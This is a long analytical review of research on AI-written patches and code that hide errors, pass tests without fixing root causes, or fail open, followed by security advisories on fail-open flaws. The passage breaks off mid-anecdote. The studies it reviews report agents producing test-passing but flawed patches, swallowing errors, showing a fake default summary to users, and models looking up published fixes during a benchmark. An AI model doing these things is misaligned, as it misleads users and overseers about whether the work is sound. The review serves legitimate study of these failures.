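With GPT-5-mini, ContraFix produced accepted patches for 184 of 200 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Two annotators with long software engineering experience read all 184, along with 150 accepted patches from a rival tool, Agenticrepair, which used GPT-5.2. The annotators did not know which tool had written each patch. They agreed on 85% of the labels before discussion (kappa 0.78), more than Kumushi's raters did.

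| Tool | Accepted patches | Correct | Too narrow | Damaged valid behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraFix | 184 | 107 (58%) | 44 (24%) | 33 (18%) |
| Agenticrepair | 150 | 47 (31%) | 22 (15%) | 81 (54%) |

So 77 of ContraFix's accepted patches were wrong, even though its oracle used more than one crashing input. The 44 narrow ones are a slightly larger share than the 19% that Kumushi's raters called symptom fixes. An example comes from GPAC, a multimedia program that keeps a table of sample sizes. The crash occurred in a function that adds a size to this table, and the patch made that function check the table first:

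```c
if (!valid_packed_sample_state(stbl))
    return ERROR;
```

Other functions that change the same table needed the check too, and the patch left them as they were.

The 33 patches in the last column removed the crash by rejecting or altering something valid. One of them was for OpenJPEG, an image library that reads files whose headers give a width, a height and a maximum colour value. A valid file may put these on one line or several. The patch stopped the attack by rejecting every file without all three on one line.

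Both of these patches return an error, so neither suppresses it. The GPAC patch protects one route and leaves others open, while the OpenJPEG patch fails closed too often. Some of the other 75 wrong patches may have suppressed errors, for example by replacing a bad value with a default, but Liu and colleagues did not record what each patch reported to the calling code. The 42% of accepted patches that were wrong is therefore not a rate of suppression.

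Agenticrepair made the second kind of mistake far more often. Its patches contained 2.2 times as many separate edits on average as ContraFix's and touched the right files slightly more often. Broad edits may have both helped it reach the right place and changed working code. But the tools used different models, so the comparison cannot show how much of the damage came from broad edits.

Some existing tests require a program to accept bad data. In a second experiment, on 225 vulnerabilities in Go, Python and JavaScript programs, ContraFix failed to produce an accepted patch for 59. Liu and colleagues judged that 26 of the rejected patches were consistent with the developers' fixes. Ten of these failed because old tests still required the pre-fix behaviour, such as silently accepting malformed input. A patch that hides the error instead of reporting it would pass such a test.

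### Six complex vulnerabilities

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 6,480 attempts by two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to fix six vulnerabilities. The password manager company published the work in August and updated it in October. The vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Spring AI, a library for building AI applications. Each needed changes in several places and was recent enough that the models had probably not seen the fix in training.

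1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look up the published fix. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the full breakdown of the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
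| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw exploitable and added a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to the 53.9% in 1Password's headline result. The study's name for such patches is FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". Some of the wrong changes in the second row rejected valid input, the same mistake as in OpenJPEG.

These averages include prompts that gave the models false information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. With only correct information, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%, which still left most patches defective. With incorrect information, it fell to 15%.

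More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, meaning that they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but kept the operation itself. Spring AI passed text from users to an evaluator that could run code hidden in that text. Both models often added a step that neutralized certain characters first. In schematic form, their approach and the correct one were:

```java
evaluate(escape(userText), FULL_POWERS);    // fragile
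evaluate(userText, RESTRICTED_POWERS);      // removes the danger
```

The first version is safe only if `escape` handles every character an attacker could use. Patches like it make up at least 15% of all 6,080, and 1Password had counted them all as fixes. According to a summary on 1Password's research page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

Fragile patches are symptom fixes, but they need not suppress an error. Escaping characters, for example, hides no failure. The study comes closer to describing suppression in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, which mentions "fragile guard code that satisfied tests" without fixing the root cause. The study doesn't count these guards or how many of them report an error. The share of patches that suppress errors is therefore unknown, but 1Password has released all the patches, so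 other researchers could classify a sample.

The large number of patches also makes the averages look more precise than they are. 1Password reports that the rate of clean fixes varied considerably between the six vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability accounted for about a sixth of the patches, so replacing one or two vulnerabilities with others could have changed the overall rate a lot.

The grading was unreliable too. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique by flyingpenguin, points to passages in the full research paper acknowledging that the same two models graded the patches and agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the graders treated the kernel developers' first fix as correct, but it contained a mistake that the developers corrected in their next change. The models reproduced this mistake in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders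 caught it in 24. Adding the other 224 would raise the share of all patches with a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. For Chrome, the graders passed many patches that moved the flaw elsewhere in the code without removing it.

flyingpenguin concludes that 1Password's figures are false. The errors it documents are serious, but they made the patches look better than they were, so they give no reason to think that the true rate of clean fixes was higher than 26%. The critique has a stronger point about the lack of a human baseline. The kernel developers made the same mistake in their own first fix, and the study did not ask human engineers to repair the six flaws under similar conditions.

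The test conditions have also drawn objections. 1Password used default tool settings and cost limits, as well as the sometimes false information, to imitate developers' working constraints. It says feedback after publication suggested these choices may have held the tools back. Anthropic responded that patches have become easier to write than to verify, and that tools should verify a patch by running the code instead of inspecting it. CyberScoop adds that the study left out newer models with stronger security skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.6-Sol. The 26% is best read as a result for two models tested on six difficult flaws in a deliberately imperfect setup.

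### Wider meanings of "silent failure"

Two other studies from 2026 use the term "silent failure" for problems that need not involve a hidden error. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) uses it for code that passes its functional tests but is insecure. The researchers ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks, all with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 results. Only 65 of the tasks were repairs. In the other 85, the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code.

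In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a defence that the task needed. In 36 it added a weak one, and in 52 it introduced a new vulnerability. One agent was asked to fix code that ran system commands from user input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but the code still ran the commands. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input. In systems where a second agent reviewed the work, the reviewer rarely noticed such problems.

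None of the ten finer categories that Bai and colleagues derived is error suppression, but the agents may still have suppressed errors. The automatic screening checked mainly for dangerous operations and for user input that could reach them, so it would usually have missed a function that caught an exception and returned a default. The 170 cases therefore provide almost no evidence about how common suppression is.

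*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) calls a failure silent if an agent submits a patch in all five attempts at a task and every patch fails the project's tests. Running the tests would reveal such a failure immediately, but checking only whether the agent finished would not. On 50 tasks from a public benchmark of Python bugs, Llama 4 failed this way on 33, GPT-5 on 19, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4.

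The five wrong patches for a task were often very similar, which Mehta attributes to the agent misreading the bug in the same way each time. Comparing them with patches for unrelated tasks exaggerates the effect somewhat, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same code. But the repeated failures show that an agent's consistency is weak evidence of correctness, and choosing the most common of the five answers would not have helped on these tasks.

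Mehta also gave the models bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix. Every model edited the code in at least 60% of its runs, though no change was needed. Only GPT-5 often left it alone. PreciseCoder's smallest model similarly made unnecessary edits to programs without bugs. Mehta did not sort the edits by type, so it is unknown how many added exception handlers or default values.

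## Error handling in code that AI agents have written

In the repair studies described so far, researchers chose the bugs and judged the patches. Coding agents also write code that people merge into real projects, and researchers have begun to scan it for handlers that swallow errors, finding a great many. But human programmers write such handlers too, and the scans seldom show what a program does after the handler runs.

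### Ignored errors in human code

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported in five distributed systems for storing and processing data. They read the reports, logs, code and fixes, and reproduced 73 of the failures. They called 48 of the failures catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data.

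Of the 48 failures, 44 happened because the software mishandled an error that need not have been fatal. Only a quarter of the other 150 failures involved bad error handling.

| What went wrong in the catastrophic failures | Share |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler contained a note such as "TODO" where the handling should have been | 2% |
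| The handler had another mistake, which any test that ran it would have exposed | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex mistake | 34% |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% |

One of the ignored errors occurred in HBase, a database that splits a section of a table in two when the table grows too large. An unreliable file system caused an exception during a split, and the handler only wrote "split failed" to the log. By then HBase had removed its record of the old section and had not yet created the new ones, so the data was lost. The developers fixed this by making the handler retry the split. Logging generally gave no protection, because the software had logged all but one of the ignored errors.

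Broad catches also did damage by shutting machines down unnecessarily, rather than by suppressing errors. In the file system HDFS, each storage machine registers with a central machine when it starts. The programmers wanted a storage machine to shut down if it was running an incompatible version, but their handler shut it down on any exception. A brief fault in the central machine then shut down all the storage machines.

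These percentages are shares of failures that users noticed and reported, so they do not show how often an ignored error does harm. Yuan and colleagues note that their sample leaves out the many errors that programs handled correctly. It probably also misses silent failures, which users are less likely to report. Only one of the 48 catastrophic failures was an incorrect result.

The researchers also wrote Aspirator, a tool that flags handlers that are empty or only write to a log, handlers with "TODO" notes, and broad catches that shut the program down. In nine widely used systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools, it found 121 new bugs and 379 cases of bad practice. The developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these. So even carefully maintained human code contained hundreds of questionable handlers a decade before coding agents existed.

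### Broad catches in commits by AI assistants

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count for AI-written code. The researchers collected 302,579 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) from 6,299 public GitHub projects. Each commit carried an explicit trace of one of five AI assistants, such as an email address or a "co-authored by" line. The researchers ran code-checking tools on the files before and after each commit and counted only new problems on lines the commit changed.

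They found 484,366 new problems, and the most common type was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. All of these were in Python, where they made up 14.9% of the problems. One example is from ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages. Claude Code had written:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is missing or damaged, the program continues without its contents and reports nothing. A bare `except:` is broader than `except Exception` because it also catches the exception Python raises when a user presses Ctrl-C to stop the program. The project fixed this handler within hours.

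The 41,374 broad catches come from a very large body of code. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced a problem of any kind, so at most 9.1% added a broad catch. Some of these catches may be good design, like a web server's last handler. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems of all types and judged about 86% to be real.

AI assistants remove bad code as well as adding it. In the category that includes exception handling, unused variables and similar faults, the commits removed 439,817 problems and introduced 432,748. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues do not give separate figures for broad catches, so the assistants' net effect on them is unknown. It is also unclear how long new broad catches last, but 22.7% of all the problems the researchers tracked were still in the latest version of the project.

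Exception handling looks less prominent in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), for which Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler of Sonar, a maker of code-checking software, scanned Java code written by five models. Each model, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4, wrote solutions to 4,442 programming tasks. Exception-handling mistakes made up 12% to 17% of each model's bugs, or about 270 bugs in 22,210 programs. This category includes broad catches that don't respond properly to the error and code that ignores exceptions it should handle.

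One of the most frequent warnings in that scan was about code that throws a generic exception (`throw new Exception()`) instead of a specific one. This makes it harder to identify what failed, but the error still reaches the caller. A total of all "exception handling" warnings can therefore include both code that suppresses errors and code that reports them imprecisely.

*AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined AI agents' changes to 945 build files, which contain the instructions for turning source code into a working program. It found 364 new problems in 66 of the files, and 63 of those problems were missing error handling. Whether a build stops or continues when a step without a handler fails depends on the build tool, so these 63 cases cannot be counted either as suppressing errors or as letting them stop the build.

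### The missing comparison with human code

None of these three scans includes the same count for human code. A fair test would compare agents' pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) with similar ones from people. No published study appears to have done this for broad catches. The nearest result is Parris's comparison of warnings about hidden failures, which covers more than broad catches.

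A comparison of agent and human code should match the kind of work, because people may give agents different work from what they do themselves. Code that reads files or calls other services needs more exception handlers than code that does arithmetic. If agents get more tasks of the first kind, they will write more handlers, good and bad, even if they handle errors exactly as people do.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) used a matched comparison to study another kind of fault, in files that describe cloud servers and networks. It compared 2,645 pairs of pull requests, each with one from an agent and one from a person in the same project and period. Agents introduced faults from a fixed list in 10.4% of their pull requests and people in 10.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.83 to 1.25, which rules out a large difference in either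 direction. The faults depended more on the task and the project than on who wrote the change.

The faults on that list have nothing to do with exceptions, so the result does not predict what a comparison of exception handlers would find. But it shows that agents' code can have many faults even when people's code has them just as often. The 41,374 broad catches show that AI assistants often write such handlers, but not whether they do so more often than human programmers.

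### Security scans of patches for the same bugs

Another way to make a fair comparison is to have models and people fix the same bugs. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) did this in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* using SWE-bench, which pairs real problem reports from Python projects with the developers' fixes. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote patches for all 21,294 reports. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano and four repair agents covered a subset of 2,294.

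The researchers scanned each changed file before and after the patch with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL. They kept a file only if at least two of the tools found something new in it. One researcher then read every remaining finding and discarded those that did not look like plausible security threats. The last column of the table gives the number of confirmed vulnerabilities labelled CWE-703, the general entry for mishandled exceptional conditions.

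| Source of the patches | Problem reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Labelled CWE-703 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 2 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 1 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | Not given |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | Not given |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | Not given |
| Developers, same subset | 2,294 | 2 | 0 |

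Llama 3.3 introduced about 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers did. Most of them let an attacker run commands or code. The four findings labelled CWE-703 are far too few to compare models with people, and some may not concern exception handling. A vulnerability can have several labels (GPT-5.4 nano's three vulnerabilities have five between them), so CWE-703 may be a secondary label on a finding about something else, such as command injection.

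The scanners' rules add to the uncertainty because Bandit uses CWE-703 for two different problems. It attaches the label to its rules for handlers that contain only `pass` or only `continue`, a statement that skips to the next round of a loop, and to its rule against `assert` statements, which Python ignores in optimized mode. Sajadi and colleagues do not say which rules produced their four CWE-703 findings.

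The filtering removes most empty handlers before anyone counts them. If Bandit flags an empty handler and the other two tools find nothing new in that file, the handler drops out. Otherwise, a reviewer may still discard it as poor style. The researchers checked 60 of the warnings that only one tool had raised, and six pointed to insecure code, four of them in developers' patches. One study of AI-written Python found 41,374 broad catches, including harmless ones, while another found four mishandled exceptions. The filtering helps to explain the difference, because it leaves out of the second count nearly every handler that is not plainly dangerous.

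The discarded warnings could be more informative than the confirmed ones. Bandit alone raised 1,383 new warnings about Llama's patches and 1,055 about the developers' patches for the same reports, a much smaller ratio than 135 to 12. These warnings cover all of Bandit's rules, and sorting them by rule would show how often the model and the developers each wrote an empty handler while fixing the same bugs. The researchers have published their data, so this comparison may need little new work, though it would cover an older model and miss handlers that return a default value.

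### Why a scanner cannot tell whether a handler fails open

Even a perfect count of empty handlers would not show how many handlers fail open. The two programs below decide whether to unlock a door.

```python
# Program A
allowed = False
try:
    allowed = is_member(user)
except Exception:
    pass
if allowed:
    unlock_door()

# Program B
allowed = True
try:
    if is_banned(user):
        allowed = False
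except Exception:
    pass
if allowed:
    unlock_door()
```

The handlers are identical, and a rule that looks for `pass` in a handler flags both. If the database is down, program A keeps the door locked and program B unlocks it for everyone, including people on the banned list. This difference comes from the value that `allowed` had before the `try` block. To detect the difference, a tool would have to follow that value through the program and know that `True` unlocks the door.

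A tool that looks at the surrounding code can still misjudge whether an empty handler is harmless. Yuan and colleagues noticed that some empty handlers are harmless because the program deals with the error just afterwards. Their example tries to convert a file name into a web-style address, ignores any exception, and then checks whether the address is still null. To avoid false alarms, Aspirator does not flag an empty handler if the `try` block changes a variable and the code right after the handler checks that variable.

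Both door programs fit this description, because each changes `allowed` in the `try` block and checks it immediately afterwards. Aspirator works on Java, but it would report neither program even if they were translated. The exemption makes sense for its original purpose, since a check after the handler usually means that the programmer thought about failure. Program B has the check, but `allowed` starts with the wrong value.

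A scanning rule that flags empty exception handlers misses a handler that writes a log entry and then returns `True`. A more direct method than scanning is to trigger an error in the check on purpose and see whether the code still grants access.

### Handlers that no test runs

Tests of agents' code seldom do that. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests that five coding agents made to Java and Python projects. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 50.4% added or changed no tests.

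The researchers also measured which of the agents' new lines were run by at least one test. They could do this only for merged pull requests from projects they could build and run, which left 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. The table shows some of their categories, but the last row is the total for all of them.

| Kind of new line | Java lines | Not run by any test | Python lines | Not run by any test |
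|---|---|---|---|---|
| `try` and `catch` (in Python, `except`) | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Raising an exception | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| `continue` | 2 | 0.0% | 204 | 90.2% |
| Return | 367 | 39.8% | 2,189 | 71.4% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
| *All kinds* | *2,068* | *28%* | *29,368* | *65%* |

Dipongkor and colleagues describe error handling as the weakest spot for test coverage in both Java and Python. In Java, tests missed 37 of the 43 `try` and `catch` lines (86%), compared with 28% of lines overall, but this small sample came from projects that were smaller than the Java projects in the full collection. Python has enough lines for a reliable figure, and the contrast there is weaker. Tests missed 65% of all new Python lines, and they missed lines that raise exceptions or contain `continue` slightly more often than `try` and `except` lines. In 64.8% of the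 agents' Python pull requests, the project's existing tests ran none of the new lines.

The figures for `try` and `catch` may not reflect the code inside handlers. The researchers labeled each line by the innermost construct around it, so a `return False` inside a handler would normally count as a return, not as error handling. Nobody has published how often tests run the lines inside agents' handlers, which determine whether a program fails open.

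The agents' own tests added little coverage of the new code. In Python pull requests that fixed bugs and included test changes, the existing tests ran 36.4% of the new lines on average, and the agents' tests raised this to 42.9%. Coverage rose in only 25 of these 141 pull requests. Among all Python pull requests with test changes, not just bug fixes, about three quarters of those with no gain in coverage did add new tests, but those tests ran other code.

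Most of the `try` and `except` lines in these projects never ran in any test, so the need to pass the project's tests cannot directly explain why the agents wrote them. An agent may have tried the code in some other way before submitting it, or may write handlers out of a habit learned in training.

Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure pull requests written by people, and people neglect these tests too. In the 2014 sample, 23% of the catastrophic failures came from error handlers with mistakes that would have shown up the first time anyone ran them.

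### Errors hidden from the users of AI-built applications

The scans and coverage figures come from established projects, where maintainers can read the code before they accept it. Many people now build whole applications by describing what they want to an agent, without ever looking at the code, a practice called vibe coding. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications this way using five tools: Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. The testers kept asking for new features and changes, as a real user would, and recorded every failure up to November 2025. They sorted the hundreds of failures into nine patterns.

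One of the three main findings was that agents repeatedly suppressed errors instead of telling the user about them. The agents wrote just enough error handling for the application to run without crashing. For example, a button in a journal application was supposed to generate a short AI summary of the day's entry. When the request failed on the server, the code caught the error and logged it in the browser's developer console, but the page kept showing "Generating…".

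Most of these users wouldn't know to open the console, as a professional developer would, so the log entry doesn't help them. But a message that never goes away is a hint that something is wrong.

The same kind of application also failed without any sign of an error. The agent had put in a placeholder instead of asking the user for a real access key to the AI service, so every request for a summary failed, and the application displayed a fixed text beginning "Today was a good day…". A user whose day had been good could easily take this for a real summary. Like the bill of zero in the first section, the text is a default value that hides an error. DAPLab files this case under problems with external services, so a count based on its error-handling category alone would miss it.

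DAPLab does not say how many of the failures involved suppression, how often each tool did it, or how many attempts each application took. It also did not compare the applications with ones written by people. Two of the five tools, Claude and Cline, used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results are not independent. The models are a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The trial shows that several tools from late 2025 hid errors from users during ordinary work, but it gives no rate to compare with later models.

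## Vulnerabilities in which an error led to access or hid an attack

The journal application that displayed "Today was a good day…" misled only its own user. Suppressing an error creates a vulnerability when an outsider can exploit it, and security advisories describe examples going back at least to 2009. Suppression can also hide an attack, because an error is sometimes the only trace that an attack leaves.

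### Three conditions for an attack

An attacker can exploit a suppressed error if three conditions hold:

- The attacker can cause the error.
- The program then falls back on something permissive, or keeps using corrupt data.
- No later check catches the result.

The fail-open login patch meets all three, because someone with a stolen certificate can cause the timeout, and nothing else checks the certificate after the handler returns "not revoked". The bill of zero can meet them too, although it involves no access decision. If a customer can order an item that makes `add_up` raise an exception, the shop charges nothing unless somebody checks the bill against the goods before they ship.

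Removing any one of the conditions prevents the attack. The program that keeps its door locked when the database is down has no permissive fallback. In the failure-oblivious experiment, Sendmail did not meet the third condition because a length check rejected the attacker's address.

The first condition also undermines a common argument for tolerating rare errors. An attacker who can block the revocation service can make it time out every time they present a revoked certificate. If the service normally times out in one login out of 10,000, and one certificate out of 10,000 is revoked, an engineer might multiply the two and expect the fail-open patch to admit a revoked certificate once in 100 million logins. That estimate assumes that timeouts and revoked certificates are independent, which is false during such an attack.

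### Error codes that counted as success

OpenSSL is a widely used library for encrypted connections. When a client such as a browser connects to a server, the server may sign part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key belonging to its certificate. The client must check that signature. As OpenSSL's *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009) explains, the library's checking function returned 1 for a correct signature, 0 for an incorrect one and −1 if an error prevented the check. Several pieces of code that called it only tested for zero. In simplified form:

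```c
if (!verify(signature))        // before the patch
    refuse();

if (verify(signature) <= 0)    // after the patch
    refuse();
```

C treats zero as false and every other number as true, so −1 had the same effect as 1.

| Signature | Returned value | Client before the patch | Client after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | Continues | Continues |
| Incorrect | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
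| Malformed | −1 | Continues | Refuses |

In CVE-2008-5077, the client rejected incorrect signatures but accepted malformed ones that it could not check. An attacker who ran a malicious server or intercepted the connection could therefore use a malformed signature to get past the client's validation. The flaw affected checks of DSA and ECDSA signatures, but not RSA.

The faulty code would have passed a test with one correct and one incorrect signature. A search for broad catches or empty handlers would not have found the mistake either, because the code contained neither. The checking function returned the correct error value, but the code that called it treated that value as success. OpenSSL's patch changed 13 comparisons in ten files, including one in a command-line tool that printed "Signature OK" for any value other than zero. OpenSSL also urged other projects to check for the same mistake.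 Oracle's *CVE-2008-5077* (2009) records a similar mistake in BIND, which answers queries to the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

Hoger (2014), in *CVE-2014-0092 gnutls*, reports that GnuTLS, another library for encrypted connections, declared certificates valid when certain errors interrupted their verification. An attacker could craft a certificate that caused such an error, and GnuTLS would accept it even though no trusted authority had issued it.

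The patch, which mancha (2014), in *CVE-2014-0092 (GNUTLS-SA-2014-2)*, adapted for an older release, shows how this happened. Functions that should have answered yes or no, with 0 for no, sometimes passed on a negative error code instead. The patch sends those error paths through a line that sets the answer to 0:

```c
if (result < 0)
    goto fail;       // before the patch: goto cleanup
...
fail:
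    result = 0;      // "no"
cleanup:
    return result;
```

It also applies the old principle of fail-safe defaults to one result variable by starting it at 0, so the code now refuses the certificate if a path doesn't set that variable.

Like the login handler that returns "revoked", the patched GnuTLS function fails closed but hides the error. A caller that receives 0 can't distinguish a bad certificate from one the library couldn't process. This matters less here because the caller should refuse the certificate either way.

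### Browsers that accept a certificate they could not check

OpenSSL also warned website owners that even after a site stopped using an affected certificate, an attacker could go on impersonating the site until the certificate expired, unless the owner revoked it and clients checked for revocation. For years, that check failed open in browsers, as the login patch did. Browsers queried the organization that had issued the certificate and accepted the certificate if no answer came.

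Browser developers call this *soft fail*. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* defines it as assuming that a certificate is valid when the browser cannot determine its status, while *hard fail* means assuming that it is invalid. The developers chose soft fail deliberately, and ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome developer, explains why. Hotel Wi-Fi may block all traffic except its login page until the guest signs in, which makes the revocation check impossible. Hard fail would also make every secure website depend on its certificate issuer's servers staying up.

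A stolen certificate is mainly useful to someone who can intercept traffic between a user and the real site, and such a person can usually block the revocation query as well. ImperialViolet compares soft fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because the check fails during the attack it was meant to stop. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) adds that these queries are unencrypted, which makes them easy to recognize and drop. The check can help against an attacker close to the website's server, who may be unable to block users' queries, but ImperialViolet points out that such an attacker can also obtain new certificates from other issuers.

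Chrome and Firefox have since moved to lists of revoked certificates stored on the user's computer. Chrome has made no routine online queries since 2012, according to APNIC. Firefox has checked a local list since version 137, as Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) explains, and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla planned to end online queries for most certificates in version 142. An attacker can still block the updates, but must keep blocking them from the moment the certificate is revoked, not only during the attack.

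A local list can also be incomplete. Chrome's list held about 35,000 of the four million revoked certificates in 2025, or roughly 1%. Google originally planned to leave out revocations made for administrative reasons, but Mozilla objects that about half of all revocations have no stated reason. When a revoked certificate is missing from the list, Chrome's check finishes normally with the wrong answer, so the attacker gets in even though the check didn't fail open.

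According to APNIC, many other programs and operating systems still appear to use soft fail. The browser case is the best evidence that failing open can be a deliberate policy, and that the policy can last for years after people have explained how to exploit it.

### Fail-open advisories from 2026

GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists advisories labeled CWE-636. Three from 2026 describe different ways an error can lead to access. The developers have fixed the flaws in all three.

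The closest to a typical bad patch is CVE-2026-53712, in a Java library for SCRAM, a protocol for logging in to databases and other services without sending the password. SCRAM has an optional protection called *channel binding*, which ties the login to one particular encrypted connection and so exposes anyone relaying traffic in the middle. To use it, the library computes a value from the server's certificate. For some newer kinds of certificate it did not recognize the algorithm, and the code did roughly this:

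```java
try {
    return bindingValue(certificate);
} catch (NoSuchAlgorithmException e) {
    return new byte[0];      // an empty result
}
```

Another part of the library treated the empty result as a sign that channel binding wasn't available and logged in without it. An attacker in the middle could cause this by presenting a certificate of the right kind. The flaw affects only applications that require channel binding, because the database software allows logins without it by default. The corrected version passes the exception to the caller and lets the application set its policy explicitly.

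Helm, which installs software on groups of servers, had a simpler flaw, CVE-2026-35205. An administrator could require a valid signature on every plugin, and Helm looked for the signature in a separate file. If the file was missing, Helm installed the plugin anyway. An attacker could therefore leave the signature out of a malicious plugin, which could run any code once installed. Helm now stops with an error if the signature file is missing.

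The third flaw, CVE-2026-107584, was in the mail server hMailServer. Some domains publish signed DNS records that tell other mail servers to encrypt messages to them and which certificate to expect. According to GCVE, hMailServer treated a failed lookup of these records as if the domain had not signed its records. An attacker who could drop DNS answers and intercept mail could then read and alter the messages. The corrected version treats a failed lookup as undetermined, and if it has no verified server to deliver to, it holds the message and tries again later. Failing closed is much less disruptive here than in a browser loading a page, because email can usually wait.

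When the SCRAM library and hMailServer could not find something out, both acted as if there was nothing to find. A similar mistake in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents, had less serious consequences. If a user had configured a password or access token for a local connection but OpenClaw couldn't retrieve it, the program behaved as if none had been set and could fall back on credentials meant for a remote connection. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-32970, and rated its severity low because they had not confirmed that it let anyone past the server's login. Another OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-42423, resembled the login handler more closely, because some commands that needed a person's explicit approval could run if the approval request timed out.

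The table applies the three conditions to these cases and the earlier ones.

| Software | How an outsider can cause the error | What the program falls back on | What might still stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL clients | Sending a malformed signature | Continuing the connection | Nothing in the signature check |
| GnuTLS | Presenting a crafted certificate | Accepting the certificate | Nothing in the certificate check |
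| Browsers with soft fail | Blocking the revocation query | Accepting the certificate | A local list that includes the certificate |
| SCRAM library | Presenting a certificate with an unsupported algorithm | Logging in without channel binding | Strict verification of the server's certificate |
| Helm | Leaving out the signature file | Installing the plugin | An administrator who looks for the file |
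| hMailServer | Dropping DNS answers | Sending mail without the required protection | A manual setting that requires encryption and a valid certificate |
| OpenClaw credentials | No method reported | Using other credentials | Possibly the server's own login check |

The OpenClaw credentials flaw is the only one in the table that does not clearly meet the conditions, although it carries the same CWE-636 label as the three above it. The label also covers programs in which no error occurs. For example, one PostgreSQL database driver let administrators list login methods to forbid, but if they forbade all six, the driver enforced no restriction.

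These advisories show that a suppressed error can let an attacker in, but not how often it does. GCVE listed 129 records under CWE-636 in October 2026, and some flaws appear twice under different numbering schemes. Nobody publishes an advisory for a handler that falls back harmlessly, so the records can't be used to estimate, for example, what share of the broad catches in AI-assisted commits an attacker could use. They also don't show how often attackers have used the flaws. The advisories for the OpenSSL, GnuTLS, SCRAM, Helm and hMailServer flaws describe possible attacks and report no actual ones.

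### The search for a case caused by an AI-written fix

A short search of public advisories found no fail-open vulnerability introduced by a fix documented as AI-written. This is weak evidence that none exists, because advisories rarely identify who or what wrote the faulty code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tries to trace published vulnerabilities back to code written with AI tools. It listed 78 such vulnerabilities between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, out of 46,831 advisories scanned. The list covers all kinds of AI-written code, not just fixes. Only 24% of the scanned advisories came with a fix for the vulnerability.

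Language models can also repair access checks well. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and agents on 46 real vulnerabilities that let web application users do things they should not. With one attempt and no tools, the eight models among them repaired 38% on average. Simple aids for finding the right code and applying the edit raised this to 66%, and the best agent reached 79%. One patch also closed a second vulnerability that had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

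A repair counted as effective if it blocked every request that exploited the reported flaw and still allowed every legitimate one. Under this definition, the decision to allow or refuse a request depends only on the request itself. In the login example, the decision also depended on whether the revocation service was running, so a patch could meet the definition while the service was up and still let unauthorized users in during an outage.

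### A crash report that revealed an attack

In 2008, a single crash report led Microsoft to a Windows vulnerability that attackers were already using. John Lambert, who worked on security at Microsoft, described the discovery in an interview with the podcaster Jack Rhysider. When a program crashed, Windows could send Microsoft a report on the state of the program's memory, and Microsoft was receiving more than a billion of these reports a month.

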